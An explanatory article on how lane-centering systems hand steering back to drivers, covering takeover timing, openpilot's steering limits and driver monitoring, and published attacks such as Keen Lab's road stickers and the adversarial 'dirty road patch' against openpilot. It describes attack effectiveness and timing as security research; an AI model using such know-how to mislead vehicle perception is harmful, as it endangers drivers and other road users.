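# Handing steering back to the driver when a lane-centering system is attacked

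## How lane centering and the driver share the steering

Lane centering is a driver-assistance function that continuously steers a car to keep it in the middle of its lane. Carmakers often combine it with adaptive cruise control, which manages the car's speed and its distance to the car in front. A car running both together has Level 2 automation on the scale most of the industry uses, which comes from the engineering body SAE. At Level 2, the driver must supervise at all times and remains responsible.

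This division of labor relies on the driver to catch the system's steering errors. Since 2019, security researchers have shown that an outsider can cause such errors on purpose, for example by placing markings on the road that the lane-detection software misreads. Such an attack tests both how far the car moves sideways before anyone acts and whether the driver notices and acts in time.

### From the camera to the wheels

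*Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) describes a typical lane-centering design in three steps, the first of which is lane detection. A front camera films the road, the software crops each frame to the road surface ahead, and a neural network marks points along the left and right lane lines. The software then fits a smooth curve to each set of points. Because lane lines change little from one frame to the next, many of these networks also use information from earlier frames to steady the result.

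The next step, lateral control, sets the desired path midway between the two lines. If polynomials with coefficients ξ_l and ξ_r describe the left and right lines, the path has the coefficients ξ_d = ½(ξ_l + ξ_r). An error that shifts both detected lines by a meter in the same direction at some point ahead therefore shifts the path by a meter there, while the same error in only one line shifts it by half a meter. A controller then calculates the steering angle that keeps the car as close to this path as its motion and physical limits allow.

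In the last step, the actuator turns the wheels. The software limits how quickly the steering angle can change. In openpilot, the open-source driver-assistance system that Sato and colleagues tested, the limit was 0.25° per 10-millisecond control step. At 45 mph, one misread frame can therefore push the car sideways by at most 0.3 millimeters. An error has to persist over many frames to matter, and each frame depends on the ones before it, because a car that has begun to turn right films a part of the road further to the right. The control and actuation steps don't check the detected lane against the real one, so if the detected lane bends where the real one is straight, they will steer the car along the bend.

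### What Level 2 asks of the driver

Under SAE (2022), a Level 2 driver must supervise constantly and steer, brake or accelerate as needed, while a Level 3 driver must drive when the feature requests it. Only the Level 3 driver may look away from the road and wait for that request, even where the two cars feel much the same from the driver's seat.

The vehicle's obligations also depend on the level of automation. One expert told Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), SAE's magazine, that a Level 3 vehicle has to deal with an emergency itself and hand over afterwards, because it makes no sense to return the driving to a person in a time-critical situation. A Level 2 vehicle has no such obligation. The vehicle-safety engineer Phil Koopman points out in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* that the automation need not even warn the driver of a problem. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2025), a technical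 specification on driver readiness, likewise requires the Level 2 driver to resume control whether or not an alert sounds. That duty is the same in cars that require hands on the wheel and in hands-free systems, which require only eyes on the road. ISO avoids the word "hands-free" because it may suggest that the hands are free for something else.

Koopman does not think that assigning the driver this duty settles who is to blame. He separates limitations, which a driver can understand and prepare for, from misbehaviors, such as a sudden swerve, that an ordinary driver could not correct in time. He counts misbehaviors as design defects, for which nobody should blame the supervising driver. His argument concerns the car's own faults, but drivers react no faster when the cause is outside the car. Whether a driver has a fair chance to correct for an attack therefore depends mostly on timing.

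### Three ways the steering returns to the driver

Drivers can override the system at any time by turning the wheel, braking or pressing cancel. Under the role table in SAE's standard, reproduced in Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, a Level 2 system disengages immediately upon the driver's request. The manufacturer decides how much input counts as a request. In *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, Paula, Bauder and colleagues (2023) programmed a driving simulator to behave much like Volkswagen's Travel Assist. Turning the wheel by 5° or pressing either pedal put the system on standby, and it switched itself on again once the car was back in the center of the lane and the driver had stopped steering. On an attacked stretch of road, this automatic reactivation could do harm, because a driver who corrects the car and then stops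 steering may return control to a system that is still misreading the lane.

In the second kind of handoff, the car issues a takeover request, which warns the driver to take over the steering. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) describes the Level 3 version. The car meets a situation beyond its design conditions, issues the request and starts a fallback action such as slowing down. The driver stops any other activity, such as watching a video, takes in the traffic and begins to drive. The driver's time budget is the time between the request and the moment the system gives up control.

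Level 2 cars also issue takeover requests, but these can leave the driver very little time. In the real-car tests of *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025), two cars gave their warnings on average 0.56 and 0.47 seconds before they left the lane. Paula and colleagues tested Travel Assist and Tesla's Autopilot on a winding country road and reported that the takeover message appeared about a second after the car had crossed the center line.

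The third case has no signal. Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, call a failure silent when the automation fails without any explicit alert, so the driver has to detect the failure as well as correct it. Their example is a car that loses one lane boundary and starts to follow some other marking. Silent failures can begin in perception, decision-making or control (*From Awareness to Intent*, 2026), and an attack through the camera begins in perception.

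To the driver, an attack that the system does not detect looks like any other silent failure. The car drifts, the display looks normal, and nothing indicates whether worn paint, a software fault or an attacker is responsible. The driver makes the same correction in each case, but an attacker can choose the place and try to make the car leave its lane quickly. Sato and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the car left its lane within 2.5 seconds, a common figure for average driver reaction time.

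The dashboard may not reveal an attack. Many cars show whether they currently detect the lane lines, and *Silence Is Not Assurance* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) checked that display against a second camera system that recorded its own confidence in the lines. The study covered lane keeping assist, a close relative of lane centering, in 39,800 seconds of real driving across 13 models from three manufacturers. The display reported "not detected" in only an estimated 47% of the seconds in which the lines were hard to perceive. In half of all low-confidence episodes that lasted two seconds or more, it never changed. Honda's display missed 10% of these episodes, Toyota's 50% and Hyundai's 54%. When the display gave no warning and the driver was not in control, the car's position in the lane over the next three seconds varied about 60% more than when both systems detected the lane lines.

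The recordings come from a collection of difficult driving, and the second camera system can also be wrong, so the percentages do not apply to an ordinary commute. They still show that a reassuring display is weak evidence that the car has found the correct lane, even without an attack. An attack may well be harder to spot than worn paint, because it can succeed by making the detector see a clear lane in the wrong place. A display that reports only whether the car has found a lane would then probably stay the same.

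### Noticing, recognizing, acting, recovering

A driver can lose time at each step of correcting a silent failure. The driver has to notice that something is wrong, recognize that the system will not correct it, act, and bring the car back to its place in the lane.

The first sign of an attack that a driver could notice may be the road itself. Sato and colleagues surveyed 100 people online, showing them still images of a road patch made to look dirty, as a driver would see it in the last three seconds before the attack succeeded. Even with the most conspicuous version, fewer than 25% said they would take over before the patch began to affect the steering, and under 20% said they would take over 2.5 seconds or more before the car would leave its lane. With the two subtler versions, the results were about the same as with a clean patch. Responses to still images are weak evidence about reflexes,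 but these suggest that people do not see a stained road as a reason to distrust the steering, and they had little reason to at the time.

The remaining cues come from the car itself, which moves sideways while the steering wheel turns in a way the road does not call for. All 31 drivers whom Paula and colleagues tested with the system on said that the car's position near or on the center line had alerted them. The simulated warning came 0.35 seconds after the crossing, too late to help. Few of the drivers could have felt the wheel turn, since 29 had their hands on or between their knees. Hands on the wheel also seem to help with the correction. ISO cites research on sudden steering faults in which drivers with their hands off the wheel steered excessively or wrongly and crossed the lane lines more often, while having one hand on the wheel improved recovery considerably.

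Drivers also become less attentive during partial automation. According to ISO, they can get worse at spotting a rare visual target in as little as 15 minutes, though much depends on the system. Drivers stay more alert when they often have to help the car than when it holds the lane reliably.

A driver can see a problem and still not realize that they need to step in. In a test-track study that ISO describes, 21 of 76 participants drove into an obstacle with their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. They said afterwards that they had trusted the car to avoid it. Drivers may be similarly slow to react when the car drifts. Lane-centering systems wander a little and correct themselves, so a driver who has seen this many times has good reason to wait a moment longer.

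Paula and colleagues timed the remaining steps from the moment the car began to cross the center line. Their drivers took an average of 0.37 seconds to move a hand, another 0.44 seconds to reach the wheel and begin to steer, and 0.65 seconds to turn it to its greatest angle. Combining the ranges for these steps, they report a "steering reaction time" of 1.18 to 1.74 seconds, compared with 0.6 to 1.2 seconds in manual driving. These are quick responses, because the drivers were young, undistracted and facing an oncoming car. Timing also started late, because the drift was visible before the car reached the line.

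Researchers start and stop timing at different events, so figures like these are easy to misread. Here, reaction time runs from the first visible or felt sign of the hazard to the driver's first corrective action. In the study by Paula and colleagues, that would be about 0.8 seconds plus the time the drift was visible before the crossing. The 0.65 seconds spent turning the wheel count as recovery. Takeover time runs from a takeover request to the driver's first deliberate control input. Liang and colleagues use this definition, and note that other researchers stop timing as soon as the hands are back on the wheel. They cite an analysis of 520 takeover cases in which the mean was 2.72 seconds and study averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The distribution has a long tail of slow drivers, which the mean doesn't show.

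Takeover time has no starting point in a silent failure because the system issues no takeover request. Takeover times from Level 3 research therefore cannot simply be used as response times for an attack, since they leave out the time the driver needs to notice the failure unaided. Neither measure includes the recovery. ISO warns that the 1 to 3 seconds typical of takeover studies end when the driver first grasps the wheel or presses the brake, and may not reflect the time needed to regain stable control.

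Mole and colleagues add that a reaction time alone says little about safety. What counts is how much time is left when the driver acts, which they express as the time to lane crossing:

time left at takeover = time to lane crossing when the failure begins − reaction time

A driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds has 3.2 seconds left if the fault would carry the car to the edge in 4.7 seconds, one of the tested values. If the fault would take 1.2 seconds, the same driver reacts 0.3 seconds too late.

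### The lane margin

How quickly the car reaches the line depends partly on how much room it has. The lane margin is the sideways distance that a centered car can move before it touches the lane line. In a lane of width L, a car of width C leaves L − C of free space, half of it on either side:

lane margin = (L − C) / 2

Sato and colleagues calculated this margin for a Toyota RAV4, which is 2.13 meters wide with its mirrors. In a 3.6-meter highway lane, a centered RAV4 has (3.6 − 2.13) / 2 = 0.735 meters on each side. In a 2.7-meter local lane, it has 0.285 meters. The margin shrinks by more than 60% when the lane is a quarter narrower, because the car's width stays the same. Any existing offset reduces the margin on that side by the same amount. A RAV4 already 0.2 meters left of center has a left margin of 0.535 meters on the highway and 0.085 meters on the local road.

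A constant steering error on a straight road gives a roughly constant sideways acceleration, so the lateral deviation grows with the square of the time. Halfway through the time it takes to reach the line, the car has covered only a quarter of the distance, about 18 centimeters on the highway and 7 on the local road. The deviation is therefore hardest to see early on, when the driver has the most time to respond.

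A car can touch the lane line without crashing. If its width includes the mirrors, a mirror reaches the line first, while the tires are still inside the lane. Mole and colleagues used a looser boundary, treating the driver as a single point that reaches the line when roughly half the car is over it. Whether the car then crashes depends on what lies beyond the line. A wide, empty shoulder would leave room for the deviation, but Sato and colleagues list hazards such as curbs, drop-offs, parked cars and traffic in the neighboring or opposite lane. They caution against relying on automatic emergency braking, which can fail to prevent the collision or can leave the car stopped where another vehicle hits it.

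In Paula and colleagues' simulator, the oncoming car was 2.75 seconds away when the drivers crossed the center line, and they spent an average of 1.91 seconds on the wrong side. If the car had been one second closer, a driver who took the average time to recover would still have been in the oncoming lane when it arrived.

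## openpilot: steering limits meant to leave the driver time

A driver may need a second or more to correct a steering error, so openpilot, the system that Sato and colleagues attacked, is designed to limit how far the car can veer in that time. Its developer, comma, makes a device that replaces a car's own lane-keeping and cruise-control functions. The company also publishes the code and the safety reasoning behind it.

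In *Safety*, part of openpilot's documentation, comma sets two main requirements. The driver must always be able to "immediately retake manual control" with the brake pedal or the cancel button. The car also must not change course "too quickly for the driver to safely react", so openpilot must keep its commands within limits. comma calls the driver's alertness "necessary, but not sufficient".

The driver's ability to retake control doesn't help until they notice a drift and decide to act, and only the limits on steering can give them time to do that.

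### A separate board that blocks or limits commands

openpilot's neural network and path planning run on comma's main device. Between it and the car sits the panda, a small board with its own processor and safety code. The panda passes messages to the CAN bus, the network that connects the car's control units, and it can refuse to pass them.

comma explains the mechanism in *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*. A variable on the panda, called "controls_allowed", determines whether control messages may go through. It switches on when the driver turns on cruise control and off when the driver cancels it. Pressing the brake must always switch it off. The accelerator originally did the same, but the current requirement names only the brake and the cancel button.

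The panda's safety code is part of *opendbc*, comma's software library for communicating with cars. After starting up, a panda with this code sends nothing until the software selects a safety mode. Once control is allowed, the code limits the size of steering commands and how quickly they may change. In most cars the command is a torque, as comma notes in *commaSteeringControl*, a dataset of steering behavior from hundreds of car models. Some makes, including Ford, Nissan and Tesla, use a steering angle instead, according to the guide to sunnypilot, a modified version of openpilot.

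comma tests this code for every supported car variant and requires the tests to run every line. It also checks the code against MISRA C:2012, a set of rules for writing safer programs in the language C. For the design as a whole, it follows guidelines from ISO 26262, a standard for hazards that malfunctioning vehicle electronics cause, which the US road-safety regulator NHTSA has applied to a generic lane-centering system. Passing the code tests is good evidence that the panda enforces its limits. Whether those limits leave a driver enough time is a separate question, which no software test can answer.

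None of these checks depends on the neural network, so comma tells hobbyists they can change the driving model, the controls or even the sensors without losing this protection, as long as they don't change the panda code or the driver monitoring. If the main device crashes or sends an extreme command, the panda still limits what reaches the car.

The same independence means the panda cannot detect an attack through the camera. It has no view of the road, so it cannot distinguish a command that follows a real bend from one that follows a false bend. It lets either through if the command is within the limits.

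The limits also depend on owners leaving them in place, since anyone can modify openpilot's open-source code. comma forbids modified versions, known as forks, from disabling or weakening driver monitoring or the checks on excessive steering. A fork that changes the safety code must still pass the full set of safety tests and cannot use the openpilot trademark. comma bans violators from its servers but cannot stop them from driving with the modified software.

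### Why the driver can normally overpower the motor

The motor in an electric power steering system produces around one horsepower and can put more torque on the steering wheel than the driver can. Bad software or a careless modification could therefore leave a driver pulling as hard as possible and still unable to turn the car.

This almost never happens, because carmakers restrict the motor. The steering unit caps the torque it will apply in response to driver-assistance commands, usually according to the car's speed. Automated parking needs far more torque, because the wheels are hard to turn when the car is barely moving, and carmakers confine it to low speeds. openpilot steers only through the driver-assistance commands, so the manufacturer's cap applies as well as the panda's.

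For developers who adapt openpilot to a new car, comma has also set a target that the driver should be able to correct the steering with less than 3 newton-meters of extra torque at the wheel. On a steering wheel 38 centimeters across, that is a pull of about 16 newtons at the rim, a little more than the weight of a 1.5-liter bottle of water. The code for some cars also reduces openpilot's torque when the driver steers against it.

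A driver who is holding the wheel should therefore have little trouble overpowering openpilot. But the torque cap also applies in sharp curves, where comma warns in *Limitations* that openpilot can produce only limited torque, so the driver may have to supply the rest. The cap limits the car's movement imprecisely, because the sideways acceleration that a given torque produces depends on the car's speed and the tilt of the road.

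### How long the limits keep the car in its lane

comma bases its limits on ISO 11270 and ISO 15622, the international standards for lane-keeping assistance and adaptive cruise control. By its account in *Safety*, the sideways limits in these standards mean that the car needs 0.9 seconds of maximum actuation to move 1 meter off its path. comma cites no study of reaction times for this figure. Its earlier target for developers was similar: after a completely wrong steering command, the driver should have at least one second before the car significantly leaves its path.

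Simple arithmetic shows what 0.9 seconds means in a lane. The results below are calculations, not measurements, and they assume a car that starts in the center of a straight lane and accelerates sideways at a constant rate a. After a time t, it has moved

lateral deviation = ½ × a × t²

and it reaches the lane line after

time to the line = √(2 × lane margin / a)

Moving 1 meter in 0.9 seconds takes an acceleration of 2 / 0.9², or about 2.47 m/s². The table applies this value and several others to the two lane margins of the RAV4, 0.735 meters on the highway and 0.285 meters on a local road. The last column gives the radius of the tightest bend a car could follow at 30 m/s (67 mph) if it were capped at each acceleration, using the formula radius = speed² / acceleration.

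| Sideways acceleration | Time to the line, highway | Time to the line, local road | Tightest bend at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.235 m/s² | 2.50 s | 1.56 s | 3,830 m |
| 1.0 m/s² | 1.21 s | 0.75 s | 900 m |
| 1.8 m/s² | 0.90 s | 0.56 s | 500 m |
| 2.47 m/s² (from comma's figure) | 0.77 s | 0.48 s | 364 m |
| 3.0 m/s² | 0.70 s | 0.44 s | 300 m |

At the steering limit that comma describes, the car reaches the highway lane line in 0.77 seconds. Even the alert drivers whom Paula and colleagues tested took about 0.8 seconds after the crossing to begin steering. A driver who took 2.5 seconds, which Sato and colleagues used as a typical reaction time, would by then be 7.7 meters off course, or about two highway lanes.

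The driver also has to act well before the car reaches the line, because turning the wheel back does not stop the sideways movement at once. After 0.9 seconds at 2.47 m/s², the car is moving sideways at 2.2 m/s. If the driver corrects with the same acceleration in the other direction, the car drifts another meter over the next 0.9 seconds before the sideways movement stops. With such a correction, the driver would have to act within 0.55 seconds to stay inside the highway line. A sharper correction leaves a little more time but increases the risk of overshooting.

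Constant acceleration is a harsh assumption, since a real car takes time to build up to its maximum. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes. The reference page *Lateral Jerk (LatJ)* attributes an upper bound of 0.5 g per second, or about 4.9 m/s³, to UN Regulation 79, the international rules on steering. With that bound, the car would take half a second to build up to 2.47 m/s². It would reach the highway line after 1.01 seconds instead of 0.77 and the local one after 0.71 instead of 0.48, a delay of only about a quarter of a second in each case. comma's figure of 0.9 seconds cannot assume a bound this strict, because a car starting from straight travel would then need at least 1.07 seconds to move a meter, however high its final acceleration.

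An attacker does not need the full limit. To move a centered RAV4 to the highway line in 2.5 seconds, an attack needs an average effect equivalent to a lateral acceleration of 0.235 m/s², about a tenth of what comma's figure allows. The panda would not block such gentle steering.

A stricter cap would give the driver more time, but it would also limit the curves the car can follow. At 30 m/s, a bend with a radius of 500 meters requires a lateral acceleration of 1.8 m/s². A car capped at 0.235 m/s² could not follow any bend with a radius under about 3.8 kilometers at that speed, and would leave the lane on ordinary curves unless the driver steered. Any fixed cap low enough to protect a driver who reacts slowly on a straight road would therefore make lane centering useless on many other roads.

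A cap that was strict on straight roads and looser in bends would avoid this conflict. But the panda would then need reliable information about where the road bends, and openpilot estimates that from the camera, whose input the attacker has manipulated.

On a bend, it is safe for the system to stop steering only if the driver reacts almost immediately. On the 500-meter bend, a car that stopped steering and went straight would reach the outer highway line in 0.90 seconds. Steering outward at 2.47 m/s² would be worse, taking it there in 0.59 seconds. This weakens comma's argument that doing nothing is always a safe option for a Level 2 system, since the driver must be ready to steer anyway.

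### Timers for an inattentive driver

Since the limits leave so little time, openpilot also tries to make sure the driver is already watching. It uses a camera pointed at the driver's face and a check for hands on the wheel. comma compares the camera to the method in General Motors' Super Cruise and the hands check to the one in Tesla's Autopilot.

comma's test code, reproduced in Qodo's *Testing Driver Monitoring System Behavior in OpenPilot*, shows how the warnings work. One countdown runs when the camera sees a distracted driver and another when it cannot find a face. Both lead from an early warning through a stronger prompt to a final alert. A distracted driver can clear the prompt by paying attention again, but not by touching the wheel while still looking away. If the camera cannot find a face, touching the wheel does clear the prompt. So does coming back into view for ten seconds,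 though half a second is too short. Once the final alert has begun, the driver has to disengage openpilot to clear it.

If the camera's reading of the driver is too uncertain, openpilot instead checks whether the driver touches the wheel. While the car is stopped, a distracted driver gets at most the early warning, but the countdown continues as soon as the car moves.

According to *Driver Monitoring*, an unofficial guide to an early version of openpilot, version 0.5 had an optional camera-based feature that was still in testing. When it was on, a loud alert sounded after the driver looked away for four seconds, and openpilot disengaged and began to slow the car after six. Without the feature, a driver could go three minutes without touching the wheel, and before version 0.5 the limit was more than six minutes.

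Even four seconds is more than five times as long as the car takes to reach the highway line at 2.47 m/s². A monitoring timer therefore cannot protect a driver who is looking away when an attack begins. It can only reduce how often and how long drivers look away. In *Limitations*, comma also warns that the monitor may miss a tired or inattentive driver, and that darkness, glare or a blocked camera can keep it from working. A driver who watches the road but trusts the car to correct itself would probably not trigger an alert.

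### Switching off or sharing the wheel

Drivers may also be slower to step in if their steering turns lane centering off. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organization funded by auto insurers, has studied both these noncooperative designs and what it calls cooperative steering, in which lane centering stays on while the driver moves the car within the lane.

IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) compares how four systems responded when a test driver gently moved from one side of the lane to the other. Ford's BlueCruise and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist stayed on, while Tesla's Autopilot and General Motors' Super Cruise stopped centering the car. Tesla drivers then had to switch the function back on. Super Cruise could resume on its own, sometimes after a delay, but only once the driver had returned to the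 center of the lane and stopped steering.

To find out whether this affects drivers, Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (*Design intent gets lost in translation*, 2024) surveyed 1,260 owners of these cars, about 315 for each make. The owners watched three highway videos filmed from a car of their make with the automation on. In one, the road was clear. In another, the car overtook a pickup towing a trailer right along the nearest lane line. In the last, the pickup and trailer swerved in and out of the car's lane before the car overtook them. After each video, the owners said whether they would steer to one side and how many hands they would have on the wheel.

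Owners of cooperative systems were 36% more willing to steer to one side on the clear road, 26% more willing beside the steady trailer and 29% more willing after the swerving. They were 40% less likely to say they would keep both hands off the wheel beside the steady trailer, and 48% less likely after the swerving. Hand use did not differ significantly on the clear road.

After the swerving, 9% of Tesla owners and 11% of General Motors owners said they would have no hands on the wheel, compared with 7% of Ford owners and 3% of Nissan owners. The difference is about five percentage points, so the relative percentages can make the effect seem larger than it is. The relative estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 22% to 67% less likely for Ford and Nissan owners. The gap in steering is wider, with a third of Tesla and General Motors owners saying they would have moved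 to one side, compared with more than 40% of Ford and Nissan owners.

Mueller suggests that drivers avoid steering when they know they will have to reactivate the system each time. That is plausible, but most owners in all four groups believed that their system stayed on when they steered, including those whose system switched off. If the design does influence drivers, it probably does so more through habit than through knowledge of how the system responds to steering. Different cars may also attract different drivers. Mueller and colleagues reduced this problem, but did not remove it, by adjusting for how often owners drove hands-free and what they would do without automation.

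The survey also found that 45% of Tesla owners and 38% of Nissan owners thought they could drive hands-free for 30 seconds or longer, although Autopilot and ProPILOT Assist required hands on the wheel. With less than a second to spare, a driver who first has to reach for the wheel may steer too late.

IIHS's protocol for rating these systems calls for designs that encourage drivers to share the steering. In *Automated systems need stronger safeguards to keep drivers focused on the road*, IIHS had already recommended that lane centering respond to the driver's steering while it is on. Defenders of switching the system off argue that this prevents confusion about who is steering, because a driver who believes the system is off may be surprised when it turns the wheel.

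During an attack, a system that switches off when the driver steers stops following the false lane immediately, but it could start following it again if it turns back on by itself before the car has passed the attacked stretch. A system that shares the steering may get the driver to put a hand on the wheel sooner, but it keeps pulling toward the false lane, so the driver has to steer against it. openpilot is closer to the sharing design, since its safety requirement lists braking and canceling as ways to retake control, but not turning the wheel.

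The survey cannot show which matters more, because owners described what they would do about a hazard they could see coming, and none of them had to correct a car that was steering itself out of the lane. Mueller and colleagues also could not study how strongly each system resists the driver's steering. Some systems that stay on while the driver steers resist so strongly that drivers complain of having to fight them. Some carmakers have responded by making the resistance strong at first and letting it fade quickly as the driver continues to turn. The resistance is then greatest at the start of the correction, when a driver in an attacked car most needs to act quickly.

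## Attacks through the road surface: Tesla in 2019 and the dirty road patch

In March 2019, security researchers reported that a few stickers on the road could make a Tesla Model S steer into the oncoming lane. Tesla replied that the driver could easily take over, treating the driver as a sufficient safeguard. A later attack on openpilot indicates how much time the driver would have to do so.

### Stickers on the road and Tesla's reply

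The stickers were one of three findings in *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), by Keen Security Lab, part of the Chinese technology company Tencent. The lab switched on the car's wipers by showing its camera a specially made image. It also broke into the Autopilot computer and steered the car with a wireless gamepad, even while Autopilot was off.

According to Leftlane News' *Researchers use 'small stickers' on road to send Tesla Autopilot off course*, the team at first found Autopilot's lane recognition robust, presumably because Tesla had trained it on many broken or partly covered lines. But software that can reconstruct a lane from a few worn fragments may also accept marks that aren't part of one, and three inconspicuous stickers were enough to mislead it. Sato and colleagues later pointed out that this stretch of road had no lane lines, so no real markings contradicted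 the false ones.

Keen Lab published Tesla's replies along with its findings. Tesla said that security updates in 2017 and 2018 had fixed the main weakness behind the gamepad attack. It mentioned no software change for the stickers, which it said were "not a real-world concern" because a driver "can easily override Autopilot at any time" with the steering wheel or the brakes, and should always be prepared to do so. MIT Technology Review reported that a spokesperson used the same argument to call the attack unrealistic.

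Tesla did not dispute the finding itself. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, called it "solid work", according to the South China Morning Post's *Tencent-backed hackers who drew praise from Elon Musk once revealed flaws*. Outside experts told FreightWaves (*Researchers trick Tesla Autopilot using stickers on the road*) that the test raised safety concerns but fell outside the accepted scope of attacks on autonomous vehicles. Their objection is about what attackers are likely to do, while Tesla's reply is about drivers and, if right, holds however common such attacks become.

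Tesla's reply is partly true, since stickers do nothing to prevent an override. But a driver can "easily" override the system only after deciding to act, and Tesla assumes that the driver notices the drift in time and corrects it properly. Its statement that drivers should be prepared doesn't show how many are. Keen Lab's summary also omits how long the car took to change lanes, so the sticker test doesn't show whether even a well-prepared driver could have stopped it.

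### A patch designed to beat the driver's reaction

Sato and colleagues presented their attack at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2021. Like Tesla in its reply, they assumed an attentive driver. They counted the attack as successful only if it moved the car sideways by the full lane margin in under 2.5 seconds, the driver's reaction time.

The dirty road patch was designed for roads with ordinary lane lines, where lane centering ought to work, and for a car driving at the speed limit with at least five to nine seconds of clear road ahead. The attacker is assumed to know in detail how the system works. That knowledge is easy to get for open-source software like openpilot, but Tesla's Autopilot has to be reverse engineered, which Keen Lab had shown to be possible.

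The attack uses a printed patch that resembles a dirty road repair. The patch makes the lane-detection network detect a bend in the lane, but the real lane lines stay visible, so the driver sees a normal lane with a stain in it. Sato and colleagues also checked the conditions that Tesla, General Motors and other carmakers say their systems cannot handle. They found no mention of such patches, so even a driver who had read the manual would have no particular reason to take over.

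False lane lines like Keen Lab's were much less effective than the patch on these roads. When the researchers drew them over the same area as the patch, they succeeded in 2.5% to 54% of scenarios, depending on the size of the area, compared with 66% to 100% for the patch.

The error has to build up over many camera frames because openpilot lets the steering angle change by at most 1.25° per frame, and frames arrive every 50 milliseconds. An attack that takes 0.9 seconds, about the average in the study, therefore lasts roughly 18 frames.

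A single frame can move the car by at most 0.3 millimeters at 45 mph, so if the effects of those frames didn't accumulate, the total would be about 5 millimeters. The car moves much further because it keeps the steering angle from one frame and adds up to 1.25° in the next, turning more and more sharply. In the simplest case, where the steering angle increases at a constant rate, the deviation grows with the cube of the time. Halfway through the time it takes to reach the highway line, the car would have moved only an eighth of the distance, or about 9 centimeters. A driver would therefore see very little deviation in the first half second.

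The false lane must also remain convincing as the car turns and the camera's view of the patch changes. For comparison, the researchers tested a pattern they had designed for a single frame, and it succeeded in at most half of the scenarios, even at the patch size at which the full method succeeded in all of them.

### Where the 2.5 seconds come from

The 2.5-second benchmark comes from a state handbook for commercial drivers. Sato and colleagues took it from the California Department of Motor Vehicles, whose handbook gives an average of 1.75 seconds from the moment the driver's eyes see a hazard until the brain recognizes it. The driver then needs another 0.75 to 1 second to act. The lower total is

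1.75 s (perception) + 0.75 s (action) = 2.5 s

Handbooks use these figures to teach stopping distances. *2.6 Controlling Speed*, in the Georgia Department of Driver Services manual, also gives 1.75 seconds as the average perception time of an alert driver. At 55 mph, the vehicle travels 142 feet in that time, before the driver begins to move a foot toward the brake.

Assuming a long reaction time does no harm when teaching drivers to keep their distance, but in a security study it makes attacks look more successful, because slower attacks still count. Sato and colleagues knew this and chose the lowest figure in the guidelines they consulted. Those guidelines also included the 3-second reaction time that the US National Safety Council uses to calculate the spacing between vehicles.

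A California Highway Patrol guide gives a lower figure of 1.5 seconds for the average driver, made up of 0.75 seconds to perceive a problem and 0.75 seconds to decide and react. This is a full second less than the 2.5 seconds used by another agency of the same state, which is a cautious planning figure more than a measurement of how fast attentive drivers react.

The figure is also for braking, but Sato and colleagues argue that it applies to steering when the system is in control. Drivers normally steer all the time and brake only when needed. With lane centering on, they also steer only when needed, and their hands aren't already controlling the wheel.

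This argument is reasonable for noticing and deciding, but weaker for the movement itself, since a driver with a hand resting on the wheel can start to turn it sooner than they could move a foot to the brake. Drivers also usually see an obstacle before they brake for it, whereas in a drifting car they may feel the wheel turn before they see anything wrong.

Sato and colleagues also argue that drivers who rely on automation take longer than 2.5 seconds to react, so their results probably understate the danger. They cite a simulator study of Tesla's Autopilot in which, by their account, 40% of drivers failed to react in time to avoid a crash that came 6.2 seconds after Autopilot failed.

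The original study, *Age and gender differences in emergency takeover from automated to manual driving* (Loeb, Belwadi and colleagues, 2019), differs from that description. Its 60 participants drove a simulated car with automated steering and speed control. One of the researchers explains in Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Age and Gender Affect Emergency Takeover in Self-Driving Cars* that participants learned to switch on the automation much as in a Tesla. The automation stayed on but unexpectedly drove toward a closed highway exit, leaving them 6.2 seconds to avoid a crash.

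Forty percent of the drivers crashed, and 21% did not react. Everyone who reacted in under four seconds avoided the crash. If everyone who did not react crashed, they made up about half of the crashes. Drivers aged 35 to 54 crashed least often, at 33%, compared with 47% of teenagers and 50% of those aged 65 and over. A few of the older participants had fallen asleep. Participants given a distracting mental task did better than those without one, and the researchers' videos suggested that the task had kept them awake.

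The study is good evidence that some people stop supervising altogether when a car drives itself, even during a short session in a simulator. It is much weaker evidence about the attentive driver in Tesla's reply. A participant who reacted after one second and another who reacted after 3.9 seconds both avoided the crash, so the crash rate cannot show whether a typical attentive driver needs more or less than 2.5 seconds.

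### Recorded roads, a simulator and a Camry

The main experiment used recordings of people driving a Toyota RAV4 between San Jose and San Francisco. Sato and colleagues selected 40 ten-second clips, half from highways and half from local roads. They attacked each clip once to the left and once to the right, making 80 scenarios. They inserted the patch into the recorded images, ran the lane-centering software from openpilot 0.7.0 (December 2019) on them, calculated where the car would go, and shifted the next image to match.

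The least conspicuous patch succeeded in 78 of the 80 scenarios (97.5%), and its successful attacks took an average of 0.903 seconds. The two more conspicuous versions succeeded in all 80, with averages of 0.887 and 0.886 seconds.

The choice between a 1.5-second and a 2.5-second benchmark hardly matters when the car reaches the lane line this quickly. Reaching the highway line in 0.9 seconds requires a sideways acceleration of about 1.8 m/s², well within the limits comma describes. A driver correcting equally hard would have to act within 0.64 seconds to stay inside the line. The car would be about 2 meters off course after 1.5 seconds and 5.6 meters after 2.5 seconds, assuming the system kept following the false lane for that long.

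The assumed reaction time matters more for weaker attacks. When the researchers used only 40% of the patch area, the success rate fell to 76% and the average time rose to 1.63 seconds. Those successes assume a driver who needs 2.5 seconds to react. A driver who began to steer after 1.5 seconds would typically still have been inside the lane, though the car would probably have been moving sideways too fast to keep it there.

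The attack also worked best when the patch was designed for the version of openpilot in use. The researchers designed separate patches for three versions with different neural networks, and each succeeded in at least 90% of scenarios. A patch designed for one version worked on another only 63% of the time on average. A software update can therefore weaken a patch that is already on the road, though an attacker who knows the new version can design another.

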